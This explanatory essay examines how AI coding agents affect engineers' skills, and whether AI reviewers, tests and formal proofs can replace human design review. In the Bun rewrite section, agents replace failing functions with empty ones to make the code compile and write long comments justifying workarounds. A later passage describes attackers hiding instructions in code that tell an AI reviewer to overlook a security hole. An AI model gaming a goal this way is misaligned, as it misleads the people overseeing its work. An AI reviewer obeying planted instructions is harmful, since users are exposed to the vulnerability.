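Surveys suggest that engineers are getting less practice. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing might make up for that, but some engineers do less of it too. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software*, 48 respondents rated how much they review colleagues' pull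 requests. The average was 3.25 out of 5 with AI and 3.92 without it. Eighteen gave a lower rating with AI, and nobody gave a higher one. But in Newman and colleagues' larger survey, a third of respondents reported spending more time on review. All these answers are about what engineers do, and although Vella and Blincoe also asked about skill, their paper doesn't report the answers.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

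The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants that mostly ran themselves while a person watched. Automation takes over the easy, regular work and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases. The operator must step in suddenly when something goes wrong, with less practice than before. Bainbridge also suspected that the plants of her time still relied on skills operators had gained by running plants by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

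The shop could end up in the same position if agents handle its ordinary payment changes. One night the payment company's service slows down, the queue fills up, and somebody has to diagnose code that nobody on the team has written or closely read. If the senior engineer manages it, she will be relying on skill she gained before the team used agents.

A control room operator may watch normal readings for hours with nothing to decide, while a code reviewer has to judge a steady supply of new changes. Reviewing could therefore provide the practice that plant operators lacked, if engineers learn enough from reading code they did not write.

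### What people understand of code an AI wrote for them

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who each built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent whose edits to their files they could accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only a few snippets of it. Then they had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Nobody had told them to expect either test.

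The students with the agent finished the page faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on the questions. They started from better code but did little better than the others at adding features. Among students whose first versions worked equally well, those who had used the chatbot tended to do better.

The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone's pages were about equally good. The differences appeared only when Balepur and colleagues asked the students to explain their code. A manager who looked only at the finished pages could not have told which students were able to supervise an agent.

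How the students reviewed the agent's edits seems to have mattered. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, and the six who accepted them by sending the next prompt answered 62%. But the first group also knew more beforehand, scoring 71% on a preliminary test against the second group's 60%. Even the first group scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot. In this experiment, students learned less about code by reviewing it than by writing it.

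Two smaller experiments found no clear loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they took half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They then scored 48% on questions about the application, compared with 52% without Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, they already knew the application when they used Copilot, which should have raised their scores, so the design may have hidden a loss.

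Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also found no major difference overall. They asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application of about 250 files. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could only search the web. Everyone then added a login feature with no outside help. After each task, the students answered questions and sketched the system's parts and how they connect, which is the closest any of these experiments came to testing design. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1 on comprehension, and the others scored 0.62.

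The researchers then looked for patterns in how the students worked and sorted them into three types:

- Eight "AI-steered" students relied on AI to plan the change. Four of the five who had ChatGPT completed the registration feature, but nobody of this type completed anything without it. They scored 0.36 on comprehension.
- Ten "understanding-gated" students understood the system and planned the change themselves, but needed help to carry it out. They scored 0.76.
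- Three "self-sufficient" students could do everything alone. They scored 0.73 and were the only ones to finish the login feature.

These scores are weaker evidence about AI than they look. The researchers sorted the students partly by how well they understood the system, so the types were bound to differ in comprehension. Three of the AI-steered students had no access to AI in the experiment, so using it there cannot explain their low scores. It is more likely that ChatGPT let students who were already struggling finish a task they could not otherwise have finished.

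Most of the understanding-gated students drew accurate sketches of the system, yet only three of the ten completed the registration feature. They understood a structure that they could not fluently build, which counts against the practitioners who doubt that anyone can review what they don't know how to build. They might well have noticed a change that connected the wrong parts, though nobody asked them to review one.

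Engineers' understanding of why their code is the way it is may suffer most. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarises an experiment in which 69 people each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about their code. AI cut the odds of a correct answer by roughly 40%. The effect was statistically significant for open questions, such as why they had written something a particular way, but not for questions such as where the code does something. An engineer who doesn't know why a queue exists is poorly placed to judge a proposal to remove it.

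People also seem to feel less responsible for such code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students who only used Google.

Storey's case of a student team lasted weeks instead of an afternoon. She concluded that the students had lost their shared understanding faster than their code had decayed. Her account is an anecdote, because she does not compare the team with similar teams that wrote everything by hand, and student projects got stuck in this way long before coding agents existed.

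Some of Storey's readers objected that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good tests already prevent such losses. She agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team must now deliberately slow down for its understanding to keep up.

### What people learn when an AI helps them

The experiments above mostly test whether people understand a particular program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn something they could use elsewhere. They recruited 52 mostly junior developers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the developers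 then took a quiz they knew was coming, without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, suggests this is because people who coded by hand ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

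Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and did the coding themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
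| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who used the assistant in the last three ways averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked by hand, so using the assistant did not by itself prevent learning. Those who asked it only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

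All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they cannot show whether skills decline over years. They also tested whether people could explain, debug or extend code, but not whether they could choose how to divide a system into parts or predict what would go wrong with someone else's division.

### Longer records

Nobody seems to have tested the design skill of the same working engineers over several years. The longest record of programmers comes from contests. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

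After ChatGPT's release, users with a stronger pattern of this kind improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain in that period. Yao found no significant slowdown among users who had also qualified for two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with somewhat higher team scores. Yao suggests that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group gets through qualifying rounds without AI.

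This is plausible, but solving problems at the first attempt can also be a sign of talent, and the change in how people practised did not closely match the release dates of Copilot or ChatGPT. Contests also reward writing clever algorithms under time pressure, which is quite different from deciding how a shop should handle refunds.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers who used AI to draft documents and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Call centre workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. These results suggest that people don't always lose skill when a machine helps them.

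The best-known sign that skills decline with AI use comes from doctors. Working without AI, they found precancerous growths in the bowel in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that this comparison does not separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. If AI did cause the fall, experienced people can lose the ability to notice things, which is the kind of skill a code reviewer needs.

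### Is it all right to forget?

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar, who has worked as both an engineer and an engineering manager, argues that not all of this is a loss, because people also take on debt deliberately. A mortgage lets people buy a house decades earlier, and a start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product is right to build quickly and tidy up later. Finance people call this leverage because it increases gains as well as losses.

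The same reasoning can apply to understanding code. Suppose an engineer needs half an hour to understand a change when it arrives, or three hours a year later. If there is less than one chance in six that anyone will need to understand it later, the team saves time on average by waiting. Waiting is less attractive if the three hours fall in the middle of an outage while customers are being charged twice. The calculation also treats each change separately, but a change is harder to understand if nobody understood the ten before it.

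The comparison with debt fits general skill less well. The payment engineer can repay her debt with two days of reading, but her junior colleague would need years of practice to make up for the years he missed. The company also saves time by taking on the debt, while he bears most of the harm, since he takes the gap in his skills to his next job.

Haldar's deeper argument is about abstraction, which lets people use something without knowing how it works inside. Programmers once wrote instructions for a particular machine by hand. Now they write in languages such as Python, other programs translate the code, and hardly anyone inspects the result. Each such step worried programmers at the time. Nobody can keep a whole system in mind, from the web page down to the electronics, so Haldar thinks engineers should understand the layer that matters for the decision at hand.

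This is right about compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. An engineer can ignore a compiler's output because the source code specifies what the program should do, the language's rules define what counts as a wrong translation, and wrong translations are rare. A request to an agent specifies much less. "Sort the orders by date" leaves little open, so an engineer can safely forget how the agent did it. But "Retry payments that time out" doesn't specify how long a customer should wait, or whether the shop would rather show "payment pending". A more capable agent would probably prevent double charges without being told, since no shop wants them, but it could not work out this shop's preference about waiting unless somebody had expressed it.

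The shop's engineers don't know how the payment company's software works. They need only the few facts about it that their payment document relies on. If the team writes similar rules for its own queue, along with tests that check them, an engineer can forget the code inside the queue and still judge changes around it, as long as she remembers the rules.

Haldar accepts that agents are not compilers yet, except for some kinds of program that a team can already regenerate from a description. Citing Bainbridge, Haldar thinks the present stage is the awkward one, because agents do enough to distance engineers from the code but not enough for engineers to trust them. On this view, the solution is better automation. Until it arrives, engineers still have to supervise agents and need some way to maintain their ability to do so.

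### Ways of keeping the skill

Shaw, Hilton and Fairbanks want people to study excellent existing software in depth, including its underlying structure, its context and the standards for criticising it. They argue that most disciplines show students outstanding work before asking them to produce their own, whereas computer science expects students to learn design mainly by writing code. They propose a curated collection of systems with commentary, but say they don't yet know how to find such systems, decide which are excellent, or balance studying good examples against creating one's own.

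Their column doesn't test the idea, but older research gives it some support. Winslow found that reading and writing programs are largely separate skills, and Davies's design-trained students, who hadn't had to turn their designs into programs, did better on plan faults, though not overall. Balepur and colleagues' results don't necessarily count against learning by reading, because their students were checking an agent's work to finish a task, which is different from studying a good system slowly with an expert's commentary. Nobody has compared that kind of study with writing code.

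Another remedy is to write the important parts by hand. The experiments support this better than any other remedy, since the students with the chatbot and the developers without an assistant both wrote their own code and learned more. Writing by hand gives up much more time with current agents than it did in those experiments, because an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day. It would make sense for the shop's engineers to write the payment queue themselves and leave the settings page to an agent. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

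People can also write the code themselves and use the AI as a tutor. Yao cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which an ordinary chatbot raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. The seven developers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant only about concepts used it in much the same way.

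Storey recommends that at least one person on the team fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and that teams record why they made it. A team could check that understanding by having the author explain the change without looking at the AI's summary. Nobody has tested such a rule, and there is little related evidence. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two developers who questioned the assistant about its code got the highest scores. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked their agent to explain the code understood it no better (64%) than those who copied the task into the prompt (65%). People may learn less from receiving an explanation than from having to produce one.

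A rule like this also takes time. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, each developer was opening about 44 pull requests a month, or two per working day. If it takes half an hour to understand a change well enough to explain it, the rule would take each developer about an hour a day. Teams that cannot spare the hour could apply the rule only to changes that would be hard to reverse, such as those affecting payments.

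Even with these remedies, a team can't tell whether its engineers are still losing skill, because work done with AI can look equally good either way. Yao therefore favours occasional tests without AI. Every few months, a software team could ask its engineers to review old changes with known design faults, some from its own system and some from an unfamiliar one with a one-page description of its rules. Engineers who find the faults only in the unfamiliar system probably no longer know their own code well, and reading it should help. Those who find them only in their own system know its history but may lack the general skill to review other code.

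## Can AI reviewers, tests and proofs replace human design judgement?

Keeping engineers in practice takes time, and a team might reasonably stop if machines could soon check code better than people. AI reviewers, automated tests and mathematical proofs have all improved quickly, and some researchers think most human review is already pointless.

### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that teams should drop the rule that a person must approve every change. In his view, coding agents can already do everything people want from review: find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its own system. An agent can take in the whole file, its tests and its history, while a person usually sees only the changed lines. It can also propose a fix and run the tests, at any hour.

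He thinks human review of AI-written code gives false reassurance. Reviewers approve hundreds of lines because the code looks right and the tests pass, and reading more carefully would only make the queue longer. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, which he considers too much for routine changes.

Monperrus reports no new experiment, and his evidence is mostly about writing code. His main example is SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, where the best systems went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. This shows that agents can produce code that passes a project's tests, but reviewers must notice what is wrong when the tests already pass. He never explains how agents would keep a team aware of its own system, and he concedes that teams may need pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations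 that review starts.

He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. One objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. He replies that reviewers of single changes rarely do this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places for it. That is plausible, since a reviewer who first sees a design in finished code sees it late. But his proposal still depends on human design judgement at that earlier stage.

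### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers are now very good at finding defects. Anthropic had a model search open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. Outside firms checked most of a batch of 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, and Anthropic checked the rest. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), the slow part is now confirming, ranking and patching the vulnerabilities.

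AI reviewers also used to reject a lot of good code. Earlier in 2026, Jin and Chen reported that models wrongly rejected many correct short programs, and even more when they had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and then checked whether the supposedly correct programs really were.

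| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected, Jin and Chen's models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs rejected, newer models, same scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| The same, after stronger tests of the programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same, after a closer look at disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Faulty programs accepted, newer models | 1.0% | 0.8% |

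Much of the fall in the later rows happened because the models had been right to reject some programs. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed faults in 39 more programs that the benchmark's makers had labelled correct, and a model had already identified the fault in 29 of them. Farrag looked hardest at the programs that models had rejected, so the lowest rates may make the models look slightly better than they are.

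False alarms still matter, because most code is sound. If 10 of every 100 submissions are faulty, a reviewer that explains and fixes would flag 9.9 of them, along with 5.3 of the 90 sound ones, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Some of its fixes would also break sound code. When models rejected programs labelled correct and rewrote them, 17.5% of the rewrites failed the tests or did not run. Stronger models raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

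Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. But Farrag had second verdicts for 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 28 of those verdicts were acceptances. To reduce missed faults, Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree before a change goes through, but this increases false alarms. If three reviewers each independently rejected 5.9% of sound changes, 17% of those changes would get at least one rejection.

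How much a second model helps depends heavily on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution, and the reviewer then had to return a final program without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
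|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

No pair of models beat Opus 4.7 working alone. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read closely, helpful reviewers repaired one flaw and kept the rest, while harmful ones discarded a working solution and started again. A reviewer that could run the code, or leave it unchanged, might have broken less. Even so, a team that writes its code with the best available model may gain little from having a second model review it.

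### Finding defects and judging designs

In both experiments, the reviewer had a full written statement of what the program should do, which most working code lacks. An AI reviewer given only the request would approve the shop's faulty refund function.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion, and people can do that without changing the code.

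A somewhat broader measure also counts comments that developers said they had acted on. By that measure, developers acted on about 67% of comments about wrong behaviour and 74% of comments about how the code was written, documented or organised. AI reviewers therefore make maintainability suggestions that developers accept, though many of these concern names, layout or documentation. Developers were also more likely to act on a comment when it came with a replacement they could apply directly (75.5% against 64.6% without one).

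Design knowledge matters when developers decide whether to reject an AI reviewer's suggestion. Most unresolved comments got no reply, but Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the developer had answered. In 112, the developer said that the code was that way on purpose. For example, one AI reviewer complained that an alert did not disappear promptly, and the developer replied that it should stay until the next page load. In 67 discussions the suggestion was wrong, and in 114 the developer had accepted it even though the comment was left unresolved. The most active developers gave design reasons in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for the others.

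Suppose the shop's engineers have fixed the refund function so that it returns the amount the customer paid. An AI reviewer notices that the basket and the checkout both use `with_tax` while refunds do not, and offers a one-click change to make refunds use it too. An engineer who doesn't know why refunds differ may accept the change and bring the old fault back.

An AI reviewer that had read the shop's one-line refund rule would probably not make the suggestion. Cynthia and colleagues also recommend giving these tools the reasons behind a design. So part of the reason AI reviewers are worse at judging design than at finding defects is that they lack information, which a team can write down but a better model cannot supply. Limited ability may explain the rest, since Epoch AI found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on clearly defined ones.

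### What tests and proofs settle

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it shows what the program does in those cases, provided its checks run. Farrag found that one of Jin and Chen's three benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them. All 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 faulty ones. Once the checks ran, every faulty program failed, along with 26 of those labelled correct.

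A proof shows that code has a particular property for every input in a stated range. Somebody writes down the property in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If a step is false, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again.

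*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs and watch for crashes. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the programs crash. More than 2^500,000,000 such inputs exist, so testing could not cover them all. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed.

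EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 particular ways into the libraries, on a model of one kind of chip running Linux. Choosing the property to prove also took little knowledge of what each library was for, because hardly any program should crash on bad input. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compressed-data format, follows the published standard. That property was more demanding, and it came from a design document that people had written.

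No published standard says how this shop should handle refunds, so somebody has to choose between two properties:

1. For every price *p*, the refund is *p* × (1 + today's tax rate).
2. For every sale *s*, the refund is the amount the customer paid for *s*.

An agent could prove that the faulty program has property 1, and the checker would accept the proof, but the shop would still refund too much after a tax rise. A proof shows that code meets a stated property, but choosing property 2 over property 1 requires knowing what a refund is.

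Proofs also rest on assumptions about the world outside the code. To prove that the shop charges each order at most once, an agent would have to assume that the payment company keeps identifiers for 24 hours. If the company deleted them after one hour, the proof would remain valid, but some customers would pay twice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the properties, the model and the assumptions. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, but a project at another company, Succinct, illustrates the same point. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct checked the mathematics in one of its papers. Most of the human effort went into the statements and definitions. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a bug.

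Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but gains little confidence from hearing that a system was "formally verified", because people use the term to mean many different things. To be reassured, a team has to read the property that was proved, which takes far less reading than the code. For example, "No order is charged twice" is one line, and an engineer who has approved it and its assumptions can leave much of the payment code to the proof checker.

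### A rewrite that inherited its design

In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes the translation of its 535,496 lines in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He used an unreleased model from Anthropic, which owns Bun. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

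Sumner did not read the million added lines. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, had the model write a porting guide from this, and read the guide himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The Rust compiler then rejected many kinds of memory error, and the code had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

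He also had to notice when the agents met a goal in the wrong way. When told to get every part to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust passed all the old tests on six platforms. According to a Russian summary, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team says it has fixed, and corrected 128 old ones. Willison (2026) found that by July the Rust version was already running on millions of devices inside Anthropic's coding tool. That is a good result for code that people mostly did not read. Liu (2026) objects that tests check known behaviour on known paths, and may miss what happens under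 stress or when operations overlap.

Deciding what to ship has been slower. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports that the stable release had not appeared by 17 August, after several promised dates had passed. Neither critic shows that the rewrite caused the delay.

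The old program supplied nearly all of the design. Sumner wanted the same architecture with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the Zig code showed the agents what the parts were and what each should do in edge cases. The porting rules also contained expert knowledge. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of them and remarks that they make sense to a Rust expert.

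The agents did face some new design questions. Zig leaves programmers to decide when to release memory, so the agents had to work out which part of the program owned each piece of data. Sumner also wanted to split the code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. This created circular dependencies between some packages, and untangling them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A compiler can detect circular dependencies but not whether the code is divided sensibly. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, thinks the original program's main problem was the quality of its code. As the creator of Zig he is not neutral, but if he is right, a faithful translation will have preserved much of that problem. The document service that Claude Fable 5 rebuilt about as well as a senior engineer is better evidence that a model can supply a new architecture, though it was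 only one system.

### People for the risky changes, machines for the rest

Monperrus in effect proposes that people review designs and risky changes while agents and tests clear everything else. Whether this finds more design faults than having people read every change depends on how well the team picks out the risky ones. Suppose that hurried reviewers who read every change notice 25% of the design faults, and that unhurried reviewers who read only the tenth marked as risky notice 50% of the faults in it. If that tenth contains 60% of all the faults, the unhurried reviewers catch 30% of the total with far less reading, but if it contains only 40%, they catch 20%. Nobody seems to have measured, in a real company, what share of design faults falls in the changes marked as risky.

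The shop's faults suggest that it is hard to sort the changes a person should review from those that agents can clear alone. A rule that sends every change to the payment code to a person would catch the unsafe retry loop. But merging the shop's three tax calculations is a refactor, a change meant to tidy code without altering what it does, and Monperrus lists refactors among the changes that agents can clear alone. A rule based on consequences would work better, such as sending a person any change that affects what a customer pays or gets back. To apply it, the team has to know which code affects those amounts.

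An attacker outside the team can also hide instructions in a comment or a name in the code, telling the AI reviewer to overlook a security hole. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem, so a team that takes contributions from strangers has good reason to keep a person in the review process.

A team can estimate what its rule misses by having people carefully read a random sample of the changes that the machines cleared. If they find no design faults in 60 changes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of cleared changes contain a fault its reviewers would have noticed. If the machines clear 900 changes a month, that could still mean more than 40 faulty changes a month.

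The arrangement also threatens the understanding it depends on. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) writes that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of their programs, and sees this as one reason for the new interest in proofs. A proof can assure a team that a program has a certain property without showing them how the program works, which they need to know to judge the next design. Monperrus expects agents to fill the gap with explanations written on demand, but such explanations did not seem to help the students in Balepur and colleagues' study.

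Bun largely avoided this problem, at least at first. Sumner kept the Rust code close to the Zig code partly so that his team could still maintain it, and engineers who knew the old version could find their way around the new one. A team whose agents write a program from nothing has no such knowledge to carry over. Reviewing the random sample can also give that team practice. If six engineers split 60 changes a month and spent half an hour on each, every engineer would spend five hours a month reading code closely, including code that no rule had marked as risky.
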